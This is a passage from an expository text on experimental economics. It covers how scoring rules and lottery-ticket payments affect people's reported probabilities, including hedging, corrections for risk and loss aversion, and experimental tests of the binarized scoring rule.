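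The last two groups received 2,000 francs for each event and could bet any part of it on that event. A winning bet paid back twice the amount in one group and four times the amount in the other. The theory predicts that anyone who bets some but not all of the money will report 0.5 in the group paid double and 0.25 in the group paid four times the bet, whatever she believes.

This happens because the bet and the report both move money between the same outcomes. If she raises her report slightly from r, each franc she gains if the event happens costs her r/(1 − r) francs if it does not. With a bet that pays double, each franc gained costs one franc. If one way is cheaper, she can do better by using it more and the other less. The two prices are equal when r = 0.5. With a bet that pays fourfold, each franc gained costs a third of a franc, so the prices are equal when r = 0.25. Her belief then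 determines how much she bets but does not affect her report.

Participants didn't follow this prediction closely. They bet something even on unlikely events, kept some money back on likely ones, and still gave higher reports for likelier events. But larger bets came with more distorted reports on the same event, so Armantier and Treich conclude that people partly hedged, taking some risk on the bet and using the forecast as insurance.

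### A game and a forecast about the same game

Economists often create this situation by accident when they pay participants both for playing a game and for predicting the other player's move. Suppose a player wins a prize if her partner chooses left, which she believes he will do with probability 0.8, and can earn up to the same amount for her forecast. If ab = 1, her best report falls from 0.72 without the game to 0.56 with it, because a lower report earns her more when she loses the game.

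Blanco, Engelmann, Koch and Normann compared this method with one that pays for either the game or the forecast, chosen at random. They found that people hedged when the opportunity was obvious but not in a more complicated game. Armantier and Treich add that many who hedged distorted both their moves in the game and their stated beliefs. An experimenter could then mistake a hedge for a strategic error, because the move no longer fits the stated belief.

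Random payment works because the player never receives both amounts. Her expected utility becomes

½ × (expected utility of the game payment) + ½ × (expected utility of the forecasting payment).

Her report affects only the second half, so she has no reason to use it as insurance for the first. In the example, her best report returns to 0.72 rather than 0.8 because the forecasting payment is still risky in itself. Random payment also halves the expected reward for each task and relies on participants treating the two tasks separately.

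In another design by Armantier and Treich, each participant plays against one partner and predicts the move of another. Neither remedy helps with stakes that the experimenter doesn't control. A manager who forecasts her own company's sales may care far more about her bonus or shares than about the payment for the forecast.

### Reading a belief off a person's own curve

An experimenter can measure each person's distortion and reverse it instead of changing the payment. Sonnemans and Offerman first asked participants to judge whether a series of 20 coin tosses came from a fair coin or from one that tended to repeat its last result. Participants then made nine choices with known odds, each time picking the pair of payments they preferred from 21 pairs taken from the same quadratic rule. A person who picked the pair for a report of 70 percent when the true probability was 80 percent probably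 also believes the probability is 80 percent when she reports 70 percent.

One participant's choices show how the correction works. The method uses two choices for each level of probability, with the outcomes swapped, and averages the results. At known odds of 60 percent, this participant's average choice corresponded to a report of 62.5 percent. At 70 percent, it corresponded to 77.5 percent. Suppose the participant now reports 70 percent for a coin. That is halfway between 62.5 and 77.5, so the inferred belief is halfway between 60 and 70:

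60 + 10 × (70 − 62.5)/(77.5 − 62.5) = 65 percent.

This participant exaggerated at these odds, so the correction moves the report toward 0.5. For someone who hedges, it moves the report away.

Offerman and colleagues developed the method and showed that it doesn't require expected utility theory. The curve captures the combined effect of risk aversion and probability weighting, so the experimenter needn't separate them. It can then correct reports on events without known odds, such as whether snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861, an example from the participants' instructions (*Appendix D. Experimental Instructions*). In forecasts about stocks, the correction reduced but did not eliminate cases in which a person's probabilities did not sum correctly.

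The method works badly where the curve is flat, as it is for a loss-averse person who reports 0.5 for a range of beliefs. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker propose avoiding this by adding a fixed sum to the payment for one outcome. If the sum is large enough, that outcome always pays more, and no report offers a sure payment. Shallow slopes also magnify small errors. With the tenfold group's slope of 0.29, an accidental change of 0.02 in a report near the middle changes the inferred belief by about 0.07.

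The correction also depends on which known odds the experimenter uses to measure the curve. For the control group in Ouagadougou, a report of 0.68 corresponds to a belief of 0.74 on the curve for simple events, but 0.81 on the curve for sums. Armantier and Treich see an argument for using the simplest odds possible, but found that even those seemed hard for some participants.

The method also does not correct mistaken beliefs. In the coin experiment, participants reported an average probability of 60.8 percent that the coin was the repeating kind, and their average inferred belief was 60.3 percent. Bayes' rule gives an average of 45.9 percent for the same tosses. Participants read too much into ordinary streaks, and the payment rule contributed almost nothing to the error.

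### Estimating risk attitude and belief together

Andersen, Fountain, Harrison and Rutström use a model of choice to infer participants' beliefs. Participants choose between gambles with known odds and also make forecasts under a scoring rule. Their choices between gambles depend on their risk aversion, and their forecasts depend on both risk aversion and belief. The estimates are the combination of risk aversion and belief that makes the observed choices and forecasts most likely under the model, which allows for some error.

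A report of 0.72 implies a belief of 0.80 if ab is 1. But if values of ab from 0.5 to 1.5 fit a participant's gambles almost equally well, the belief could be between 0.76 and 0.83. Estimating ab and the belief together includes this uncertainty in the result, whereas correcting the report with a single value of ab leaves it out.

This approach doesn't require a full curve from every participant, but it relies more on theory. A model that allows only for risk aversion will be wrong about someone who also weights probabilities. Like the curve method, the approach was designed for forecasters who have no other stake in the event.

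### Correcting for loss aversion

Loss aversion can explain the many reports of exactly 0.5 if people treat the guaranteed payment as their reference point. Smooth risk aversion cannot explain them. The Amsterdam experiment that offered €12 for a report of 0.5 tested a correction based on this idea. The correction kept the quadratic rule but divided every shortfall below €12 by a number L.

For example, a report of 0.8 ordinarily paid €14.52 if the event happened and €7.32 if it did not. With L = 3.7, a value based on earlier estimates for the general population, the lower payment rose to about €10.74, so loss-averse participants had less reason to shift their report toward 0.5.

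The experiment assigned 183 students to four groups. One group had the ordinary rule, one had an L of 1.5 for everyone, one had an L of 3.7 for everyone, and the last had an individual L for each participant, based on a choice among 12 coin-flip gambles. With L = 3.7, average reports were almost identical to the true probabilities, and reports of exactly 0.5 fell from 40 to 10 percent. The average size of the error also fell by about half, so the improvement wasn't just due to high and low reports canceling out. Individual corrections did no better than the common one, which suggests that a single choice among gambles measures a person's loss aversion too roughly to help much.

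The correction's success doesn't prove that loss aversion caused the original distortion. Smaller penalties make reports far from 0.5 more attractive to anyone, including people who had chosen 0.5 because it was simple or because they disliked risk in general. Smaller penalties can also push reports too far from 0.5. With L = 3.7, a risk-neutral participant who believes the probability is 0.6 earns the most on average by reporting 0.85.

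## How does payment in lottery chances remove the effect of risk attitudes?

To correct a report for risk aversion or loss aversion, an experimenter first has to measure something about the reporter, such as her choices at known odds. With the binarized scoring rule, the experimenter can skip that step, because the reporter ends up with one of only two payoffs. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, gave the rule its name. For a single event it works like this:

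1. The reporter states a probability, r.
2. The event happens or it doesn't, and the experimenter works out the squared error, which is (1 − r)² if it happens and r² if it does not.
3. The experimenter draws a number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely.
4. The reporter wins a fixed prize if her squared error is smaller than the draw, and otherwise gets nothing.

Suppose she reports a 0.7 chance of rain. If it rains, her squared error is 0.09, so any draw above 0.09 wins and her chance of the prize is 91 percent. If it stays dry, her squared error is 0.49 and her chance is 51 percent. These are the scores 1 − (1 − r)² and 1 − r² from the quadratic rule, used as chances instead of sums of money.

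If her belief is 0.8, her overall chance of winning with that report is 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.51 = 0.83. The truthful report gives her a chance of 0.84, and a report of 0.6 gives her a chance of 0.80.

A report of 0.7 still narrows the gap between her chances of winning on a rainy day and on a dry one, but this no longer protects her from risk. She either wins the prize or doesn't, and a lower report only reduces her overall chance of winning.

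### Why the utility function drops out

Call the larger payoff A and the smaller one B, and let P be her overall chance of getting A. Her expected utility is

P × u(A) + (1 − P) × u(B) = u(B) + P × [u(A) − u(B)].

Her report affects P and nothing else. As long as she prefers A to B, the bracket is positive, so she ranks reports by P whatever the shape of her utility function. With the quadratic scores as chances,

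P = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²,

which is highest at r = p. The proof doesn't require her to be risk averse, or the experimenter to know how much other money she has. Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008), in *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences*, put the same point geometrically: utility may curve in money, but expected utility is a straight line in the chance of winning the better of two prizes.

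The reporter with constant absolute risk aversion, whose best report under the quadratic rule was 0.72 with a prize of $10, is just as risk averse when she is paid in lottery chances. If she reports her true belief, she has an 84 percent chance of $10, which is worth $7.57 to her, well below its average payment of $8.40. If she reports 0.72, her chance falls to 83.4 percent, which is worth $7.49. Her risk aversion lowers the value of both gambles but doesn't change which one she prefers.

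In theory, the binarized rule also removes the effect of prize size. This reporter's best report is 0.8 at any prize, whereas raising the prize under the quadratic rule made her shade her report further toward 0.5.

### Means and medians

Hossain and Okui's proof covers more than single events. A shopkeeper might predict tomorrow's sales, for example. The experimenter chooses a loss function, which turns the distance between the prediction and the actual figure into a penalty, and draws a number uniformly between 0 and some maximum, M. The shopkeeper wins if the loss is smaller than the draw. If no loss can exceed M, the chance of winning is

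1 − (expected loss)/M,

so the best prediction is the one with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose sales will be 0, 10 or 50 units, each with a chance of one third. The mean is 20 and the median is 10. With squared error as the loss and M = 2,500, predicting 20 wins 81 percent of the time and predicting 10 wins 77 percent. With absolute error as the loss and M = 50, predicting 10 wins 67 percent of the time and predicting 20 wins 60 percent. Under squared error, the best prediction is always the mean, because the expected loss is the variance plus the squared distance between the prediction and the mean. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median, because raising the prediction by one unit adds a unit of loss if sales are lower and removes a unit if they are higher, and these effects balance when half the probability lies on each side.

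M has to be large enough. With squared error and M set at 400, any miss of 20 units or more loses for certain, so the shopkeeper does best to ignore the outcome of 50 and predict 5, the mean of the other two. Some quantities have no upper limit, so the loss can exceed any M. Hossain and Okui show that the best prediction still approaches the mean as M grows, if extreme values are rare enough. If the distribution is also symmetric, the best prediction equals the mean once M is large enough. But a larger M weakens the incentive. Predicting 10 units away from the mean lowers the chance of winning by 4 percentage points when M is 2,500, and by 1 point when M is 10,000.

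### From bargaining to beliefs

Economists paid people in chances of winning before they used the method to elicit beliefs. According to *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Oechssler and Sofianos, 2019), Smith proposed the idea in 1961, and Roth and Malouf independently proposed it and put it into practice in 1979. Roth and Malouf were studying bargaining, where theories often make different predictions for cautious and bold negotiators. If the negotiators divide lottery tickets instead of money, their attitudes to risk should no longer matter.

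Berg, Daley, Dickhaut and O'Brien showed in 1986 that an experimenter could also induce a chosen risk attitude. Suppose participants earn between 0 and 2 "francs", and x francs give a chance of (x/2)² of winning a dollar. One franc then gives a 25 percent chance of winning, while a coin flip between 0 and 2 francs gives a 50 percent chance. Anyone who wants the dollar should take the coin flip, so even a risk-averse person should act like a risk seeker when choosing between amounts of francs.

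Allen (1987) and McKelvey and Page (1990) appear to have been the first to combine lottery payment with the quadratic rule, according to *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012). Allen's version covered only the probability of an event. Schlag and van der Weele extended it at about the same time as Hossain and Okui, who generalized it to any loss function. The journal version of Hossain and Okui's work, *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), reports that people came closer to the true probability under the binarized rule than under the quadratic rule.

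### Matching a bet with a lottery

Grether and Karni proposed another mechanism that pays in lottery chances. The reporter can win a prize through either a bet on rain or a lottery with a known chance of winning. She states the chance r at which she would find the two equally good. The experimenter then draws a number q uniformly from 0 to 1. If q is above r, she plays a lottery that she wins with chance q. Otherwise she gets the bet and wins if it rains.

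If her belief is 0.8, the bet gives her an 80 percent chance. Suppose she states 0.7 and the draw is 0.75. She then has to play a lottery with a 75 percent chance, although she would rather have the bet. If she states 0.9 and the draw is 0.85, she is stuck with the bet and misses a better lottery. The truthful report always gives her whichever is better. Averaged over all draws, her chance of winning is

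rp + (1 − r²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2.

At a belief of 0.8, reports of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 win 82, 81.5 and 80 percent of the time. Misreporting reduces the chance of winning by exactly half as much as under the binarized quadratic rule, so the incentive for precision is even weaker.

The mechanism may be easier to understand, though. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends presenting mechanisms of this kind as a list of simple choices. Each row would offer a choice between the bet on rain and a lottery, with the lottery's chance of winning rising from row to row, and one randomly selected row would determine the payment. The reporter has to treat each row as if it were the only one and decide where the lottery becomes better than the bet. Under the binarized rule, she has to combine her belief with two different chances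 of winning. Hossain and Okui, however, regard the mechanism as more complicated than theirs and hard to extend beyond probabilities to quantities such as a mean.

### Treating two gambles as one

Under the binarized rule, the event determines the reporter's chance of winning the prize, and a random draw then determines whether she wins. Harrison and colleagues use the example of a red or white ball and a prize of $50. A participant who reports a 30 percent chance of red has a 51 percent chance of winning if the ball is red and a 91 percent chance if it is white. If she also believes that the chance of red is 30 percent, her overall chance of winning is 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 79 percent. Reduction of compound lotteries means that she regards this two-stage gamble as equivalent to a single gamble with a 79 percent chance of $50.

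A person who doesn't combine her chances into one overall chance of winning can hedge in points just as she would in dollars. Suppose she values each chance of winning at its square root and averages those values over the two outcomes of the event. If her belief is 0.8, her best report is 0.74, the same as for someone with square-root utility who is paid in money under the quadratic rule.

If she does reduce the gamble, the rule can work even when she doesn't maximize expected utility. With only two payoffs, a report that gives a higher chance of the prize is better by the very weak standard of stochastic dominance, which requires at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payment and a better chance of reaching some level. Hossain and Okui show that the truthful report is best under any theory in which people prefer dominant gambles. One such theory is Machina's, which drops the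 independence axiom, the most disputed assumption of expected utility theory.

It also includes rank-dependent utility. Under the quadratic rule, decision weights led the earlier reporter to report 0.60 when her belief was 0.8. Now that she is paid in lottery chances, she applies her weighting function to her overall chance of winning. That chance is 84 percent if she tells the truth and 80 percent if she reports 0.60, and she gives these chances weights of about 0.63 and 0.60. Telling the truth is best because a higher chance always gets a higher weight. This again depends on reduction, because she has to combine the chances before she weights them.

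The original prospect theory of Kahneman and Tversky needs an extra condition. In the form Hossain and Okui consider, the chances of winning and losing each get a weight, and the two weights need not add to 1. A person can then prefer a lower chance of the main prize if the consolation payment is attractive. With the same weighting function and a consolation payment worth 90 percent as much as the prize, a 20 percent chance of the prize looks slightly better than a 50 percent chance. Hossain and Okui rule this out by assuming that winning feels like a gain and losing does not. In practice, this means paying participants who lose nothing or charging them a penalty.

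All these results assume that the reporter's beliefs behave like probabilities. A reporter who has a range of probabilities in mind and judges each report by its worst case gives the same report when paid in lottery chances as under the quadratic rule, because her caution doesn't come from risk aversion.

### A draw she can trust

The chance of winning equals the quadratic score only if every draw between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A suspicious reporter may expect low draws, because these save the experimenter money. Suppose she thinks the likelihood of a draw falls steadily from its highest value at 0 to nothing at 1. She then thinks a report with a squared error of e has a (1 − e)² chance of winning instead of 1 − e, and if she believes the event has a probability of 0.8, her best report is 1. If she instead thinks the likelihood rises steadily from nothing at 0 to its highest value at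 1, her best report is 0.61. Honesty is still best if she expects the experimenter to cheat her out of half her wins whatever she reports, because that halves all her chances equally.

Harrison and colleagues took care over this in their laboratory. They paid one randomly chosen participant a flat $25 to check the procedure, put an envelope on the wall containing the ball that determined the proportion of red balls, and counted the balls publicly at the end. Participants rolled two ten-sided dice themselves and won $50 if the number was no higher than the points they had earned.

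### A stake in the event

Lottery payment does not solve the problem of outside stakes. If the reporter receives an extra sum k when the event happens, the prize comes on top of k in that case, and a risk-averse person values it less. With constant absolute risk aversion a, her best report satisfies

logit r = logit p − ak.

The binarized rule removes the quadratic rule's other term, −ab(2r − 1), but leaves the reporter's hedge against her stake in the event. Under the quadratic rule, the reporter with a belief of 0.8 stated 0.40 because she stood to gain twice the prize from the event. Under the binarized rule, which is supposed to be safer, she states 0.35, slightly further from her belief.

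A reporter can also have a non-financial stake in the outcome. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) discusses partisans who forecast an election. Suppose a Democrat believes her candidate has an even chance, and would enjoy the prize one and a half times as much if he won. She reports 0.6, as would a neutral observer who believes 0.6, and we can't tell the two apart from their choices between bets. She also reports 0.6 under the Grether and Karni mechanism, because the bet pays her when her candidate wins, which is when she values the prize more.

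Tsakas proposes a follow-up question that at least shows the direction of the distortion. The experimenter offers to donate to the Democratic campaign, which would raise the candidate's chances a little. The reporter chooses between two coin flips. The first results in both the prize and the donation or neither, and the second results in just the prize or just the donation. Someone who values the prize more after a Democratic victory wants the two to come together, so if she chooses the first coin flip, her earlier report was too high. If she chooses the second, it was too low, and if she is indifferent, it was truthful.

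Hossain and Okui think stakes are unlikely to matter in the laboratory, where participants have no reason to care about the color of a ball. In *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014) agree about the laboratory but warn that it may be less natural to assume this indifference in the field.

### Do lottery tickets make people risk neutral?

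If people reduce compound lotteries and prefer a higher chance of winning, they should act as if they were risk neutral in any task that pays in lottery tickets. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1995), in *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, tested this by asking people to choose between lotteries and to value them, paying one group in money and another in tickets. The ticket group deviated significantly more from risk-neutral behavior, and the difference grew when participants could easily look up each lottery's expected value. Access to expected values should have helped people who were trying to maximize their tickets, so arithmetic mistakes can't be the whole explanation. According to Oechssler and Sofianos, experimenters practically stopped using the method after the work appeared in a journal in 1999.

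Earlier evidence from auctions had been more favorable, at least for some participants. In the sealed-bid auctions that Berg and colleagues reviewed, each of four bidders knew what the item was worth to her, and the highest bidder paid her own bid. A risk-neutral bidder should offer three quarters of her value, while a risk-averse one bids more to improve her chance of winning. With money payments, each extra unit of value raised bids by about 0.11 more than risk neutrality predicts. With lottery payments, the excess was 0.05 for newcomers and below 0.01 for those who came back for a second set of auctions. But it stayed at 0.11 for people who had previously bid for money, which suggests that they kept their old habits.

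Harrison and colleagues object to using auctions to test lottery payment because the predicted bids assume that bidders also respond correctly to each other's strategies. If bids differ from the prediction, that assumption could be wrong even if lottery payment works. In *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* (2012), Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout therefore tested individual choices between lotteries. Some participants made only one choice, so their results did not depend on how people treat a series of choices when only one is paid. Participants were generally risk averse when the lotteries paid money, and paying in chances produced a statistically significant shift toward risk neutrality. The shift also appeared when people made several choices and were paid for one of them. This is evidence against the claim that lottery payment makes matters worse, but many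 people can remain risk averse even after such a shift.

Oechssler and Sofianos then found no shift at all. They gave 119 people in Heidelberg two standard tests of risk attitude, with each token worth a one percent chance of €5. In one task, participants chose among four coin flips:

| Tokens if heads | Tokens if tails | Average tokens | Choice if tokens were money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38 | 38 | Risk averse |
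| 52 | 28 | 40 | Risk averse |
| 72 | 16 | 44 | Risk neutral |
| 84 | 0 | 42 | Risk seeking |

The third wins 44 percent of the time, so anyone who wants the €5 should take it. Only 34 percent of participants did. The 58 percent who took one of the first two gave up four to six percentage points of winning chance for a steadier number of tokens, though steadiness had no value in itself. In the other task, participants went down a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, and only 17 percent switched to the riskier one at the right row. Only 10 percent made the risk-neutral choice in both tasks.

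Mistakenly choosing the first coin flip over the third cost only 30 cents on average, so some participants may not have thought hard about it. But weak incentives alone would not explain why participants erred toward caution so much more often than toward risk. They seem to have treated tokens like money.

The comparison with money payments is less certain, because Oechssler and Sofianos took the money results from earlier studies in the same laboratory and did not randomly assign people to the two methods. For the ten-row list, the tasks were identical apart from the scale of the payments, and the choices of 947 earlier participants looked much like those of the token group. In *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021) again report that less than half of participants behaved as if they were risk neutral in either task.

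Oechssler and Sofianos point to another way of removing risk, which is to pay the average of many draws from the chosen lottery. Niemeyer, Reiss and Sadrieh tried this with the ten-row list and found that most people then chose as if they were risk neutral. An experimenter can roll dice fifty times and pay the average, but can't do the same for a forecast of a single election because the election happens only once.

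## Does the binarized scoring rule make people report truthfully?

People often treat lottery tickets like money when they choose between gambles, so they may also hedge when a scoring rule rewards them with chances of winning a prize. Experiments suggest that many do. Their reports are usually closer to the known probability under the binarized rule than under the quadratic rule. But in the most detailed experiment, more than half of the reports were wrong when the known probability was 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.8. Participants reported more accurately when the experimenters didn't show them how their reports changed their chances of winning.

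### The binarized rule against the quadratic rule

Hossain and Okui tested the quadratic and binarized rules on 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw how many of the 100 balls in an urn were red, blue and black, and reported the chance of drawing a certain color. After ten unpaid practice rounds, the students made one paid report under each rule, in random order. The quadratic rule paid 600 yen minus 800 times the squared error. The binarized rule either paid 600 yen or took 200 yen from a starting sum of 1,000. A truthful report earned the same amount on average under both rules.

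In the 2010 version of Hossain and Okui's paper, the root mean squared error of reports was about 10 percentage points under the binarized rule and 13 under the quadratic rule (mean squared errors of 106 and 170). The slope of a line relating reports to known probabilities was 0.92 under the binarized rule and 0.84 under the quadratic rule, where truthful reporting gives 1. At a known probability of 0.2, the line gives a report of 0.21 under the binarized rule and 0.25 under the quadratic rule, but at 0.8 both lines give about 0.76. Their tests rejected exact truthfulness under both rules.

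Their analysis leaves out 30 of the 306 paid reports as missing or abnormal. In the published version, they dropped reports that were off by more than 0.2, unless the report lay between the known probability and 0.5, along with the least accurate 5 percent. The first criterion can exaggerate conservatism, because it keeps some large errors toward 0.5 and removes equally large errors in the other direction. But they applied it to both rules, and they say other criteria gave similar results.

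In a second experiment, 62 students in Hong Kong predicted companies' earnings from ten forecasts each. The possible earnings were spread symmetrically around the mean, so in theory even a risk-averse person should have reported the mean under the quadratic rule. As expected, the two rules performed about equally well. The binarized rule therefore helped only in the task where risk aversion should have mattered.

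The students in Japan read about both rules and may have guessed that the experimenters were comparing them. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, avoided this problem by comparing separate groups. They recruited 120 people at the University of Melbourne and started half with each rule. Participants reported the chance of drawing a red ball from urns with 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 red balls out of 100, and later made choices used to measure their risk attitudes. The table shows the results for the four urns that were not evenly split. If everyone had told the truth, their reports for these urns would have been 0.325 away from 0.5 on average.

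| Participants | Average error, binarized | Average error, quadratic | Distance from 0.5, binarized | Distance from 0.5, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk averse | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Risk neutral | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Risk seeking | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| All | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The binarized rule clearly helped the risk-averse participants, who made up 60 percent of the sample. The differences for the other two groups were not statistically significant, though only 17 participants were risk seeking. Under the binarized rule, the three groups gave similar reports. This is good evidence that risk aversion distorts quadratic reports and that lottery payment removes the distortion. But even under the binarized rule, the average report was only 0.24 away from 0.5, and risk-neutral participants were no more accurate than the others. Something besides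 risk aversion was therefore also moving reports toward 0.5.

Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout studied reports on an urn whose exact contents participants didn't know. Separate groups saw the same balls and faced the same scoring formula, but one group earned money and the other earned chances of a prize. Their reports differed as we would expect if paying in chances of a prize made people act as if they were risk neutral. Healy and Kagel's presentation slides, *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, summarize the result as a tie between the binarized rule and quadratic reports corrected for risk aversion, with both ahead of uncorrected quadratic reports. This task is closer to the ones in which researchers usually need to measure beliefs. But nobody knows what the participants believed, so the comparison can't show that either group told the truth.

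### What participants in Pittsburgh knew about their incentives

The binarized rule can outperform the quadratic rule and still fail to elicit people's beliefs. Danz and colleagues argue that a method should be behaviorally incentive compatible, meaning that it leads real people, and not only the idealized people in the proof, to report truthfully. They propose two minimal tests. Participants should report more truthfully when they know more about the incentives, and most should pick the truthful option when they choose directly among the payoffs the rule offers.

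For the first test, they ran their task with the red and blue urns at the University of Pittsburgh, with about 60 students in each treatment. The induced probabilities were 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and the prize was $8. All participants learned that their most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning. The treatments differed in what else they learned:

- **Information.** The instructions described how the rule worked. As a participant moved a slider to choose her report, the screen showed her chance of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue. After each of the ten rounds, she saw the chance she had earned.
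- **Calculator.** Participants had the same information and a calculator that combined the two chances into one overall chance for any belief they entered.
- **No Information.** Participants saw neither the description nor the chances.
- **Feedback.** Participants started as in No Information but saw the chance they had earned after each round.
- **Description.** The instructions described the rule in words, but participants never saw the chances.

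The description did not use squared errors. A computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the urn is red, the participant wins when her report is above the smaller number, and if it is blue, she wins when her report is below the larger one. The probability that both numbers exceed her report r is (1 − r)², so her chance of winning with a red urn is 1 − (1 − r)², the same as under the binarized rule.

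Danz and colleagues call a report false if it differs at all from the induced probability. The table gives the percentage of false reports before participants saw any draws. The last three columns divide up the false reports at probabilities other than 0.5.

| Treatment | False at 0.5 | False at other probabilities | Toward 0.5 | Away from 0.5 | Past 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 | 17.2 | 7.2 |
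| Calculator | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 | 16.4 | 6.5 |
| No Information | 23.7 | 20.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 23.6 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 25.5 | 40.6 | 8.7 | 27.5 | 4.3 |
| Description | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10.8 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Information about the incentives more than doubled the rate of false reports at probabilities other than 0.5, and most of the extra errors were toward 0.5. At 0.5 itself, where a truthful report gives the same chance of winning the prize under either outcome, the information made almost no difference. In the Information treatment, 15 percent of participants reported truthfully in all ten rounds, compared with 50 percent in the No Information treatment.

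Few of these errors were slips. The average false report in the Information treatment was off by 0.17, and 41 percent of reports at probabilities other than 0.5 were false even when Danz and colleagues ignored errors of up to five percentage points. Confusion about the question can't explain the difference between treatments, because the No Information group answered the same question.

The calculator removed the pull toward 0.5 but not the high rate of errors. Using these treatments, Danz and colleagues estimate that roughly 38 percent of the false reports at probabilities other than 0.5 come from the task itself, 25 percent from a failure to combine the two chances, and 37 percent from some other feature of the incentives. This estimate assumes that the calculator fixed every failure to combine the chances and changed nothing else. It probably didn't fix them all, since participants in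 the Calculator treatment who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking made fewer false reports, so others may have struggled to use the calculator.

The Feedback treatment supports only part of the argument. As participants learned about their incentives, the share of false reports at probabilities other than 0.5 rose from 20 to 41 percent. Danz and colleagues regard this as further evidence of center bias, partly because errors became more common at these probabilities than at 0.5. But most of the increase came from reports that were too extreme, so feedback seems to have made people less truthful without making most of them more conservative.

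The Information treatment also affected the reports participants made after seeing balls drawn from the urn. When Bayes' rule gave a probability between 0.15 and 0.35 or between 0.65 and 0.85, participants reported exactly 0.5 in 11.6 percent of cases with information and 2.9 percent without it. Many participants made mistakes in updating, but that alone wouldn't produce such a difference, since both groups solved the same problems.

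Some participants said afterward that they had misreported on purpose. One, who described themselves as "pretty risk adverse", had mostly reported 0.5 to guarantee a 75 percent chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had selected. Another thought 75 percent was the best chance available, although a truthful report of 0.8 would have given them an 84 percent chance. In the Information treatment, 70 percent of participants said they had always reported their most accurate guess, compared with 85 percent in No Information.

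### Why 0.89 can tempt someone who believes 0.99

The chances that participants saw on the screen can make a conservative report seem worthwhile. The next table shows what a participant gains and loses by reporting 0.1 less than she believes.

| Belief | Report | Loss if the likely outcome occurs | Gain if the unlikely outcome occurs | Points gained per point lost | Odds of the likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
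| 0.70 | 0.60 | 7 points | 13 points | 1.9 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 5 points | 15 points | 3 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 3 points | 17 points | 5.7 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.2 points | 18.8 points | 15.7 | 99 to 1 |

Each change lowers her overall chance of winning by exactly one percentage point. But the more certain she is, the better the trade looks if she compares the gain with the loss without fully weighing how likely each one is. At a belief of 0.99, she should refuse the trade, because the outcome she expects is 99 times as likely as the other. But if she treats the unlikely outcome as having a 7 percent chance instead of 1 percent, she will prefer to report 0.89.

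Danz and colleagues did not test a probability of 0.99, but they found that reports moved a larger share of the way to 0.5 at the more extreme of the probabilities they used. They estimate that this share was 29 percent when the known probability was 0.2 or 0.8, and 15 percent when it was 0.3 or 0.7. At those rates, the average report would be about 0.71 for a known probability of 0.8 and 0.67 for 0.7.

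Another scoring formula wouldn't remove the temptation, because every incentive-compatible scoring rule has this asymmetry, as Healy and Kagel point out. If she believes the probability is 0.99, moving her report very slightly from 0.99 toward 0.5 must gain 99 times as much in the unlikely outcome as it loses in the likely one. Otherwise, she would do better by reporting something other than 0.99.

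### Choosing among the payoffs alone

For their second test, Danz and colleagues removed the question about beliefs. They gave 162 people a list of 11 pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red ticket and one blue. The tickets had the same chances of winning that the binarized rule gives for reports of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. One pair, for example, had a red ticket with a 36 percent chance of winning $8 and a blue ticket with a 96 percent chance. Participants chose a pair twice, knowing that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20 percent in one choice and 30 percent in the other.

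With a 20 percent chance that the red ticket would count, 51 percent of participants chose a pair with more equal chances than the best one, and 20 percent chose a pair with less equal chances. With a 30 percent chance, the figures were 38 and 19 percent. So at most 29 percent chose the best pair in the first case and 43 percent in the second. Weak incentives again can't explain why so many more people erred toward equal chances than away from them.

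These participants had no belief to report and no slider to set wrongly, so many of them must have chosen the middle because of the payoffs themselves. But their choice was harder in one respect, because Danz and colleagues didn't advise them how to choose, whereas they told participants in the reporting treatments that accuracy would maximize their chance of winning. People who can't find the best pair by themselves might still follow advice like that.

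### What this implies about risk aversion

In theory, risk aversion does not affect reports under the binarized rule. Consistent with this, Danz and colleagues found that participants' risk attitudes did not predict false or conservative reports in the Information, Calculator or No Information treatments.

They then tested the quadratic rule online with two groups of 60. At probabilities other than 0.5, 39 percent of reports were false in the group that saw the payoffs, compared with 26 percent in the group that did not. Risk attitudes again did not predict false reporting. Researchers had long taken conservative reports under the quadratic rule as a sign of risk aversion. That inference is unreliable if people also report conservatively under the binarized rule, which is supposed to make risk aversion irrelevant.

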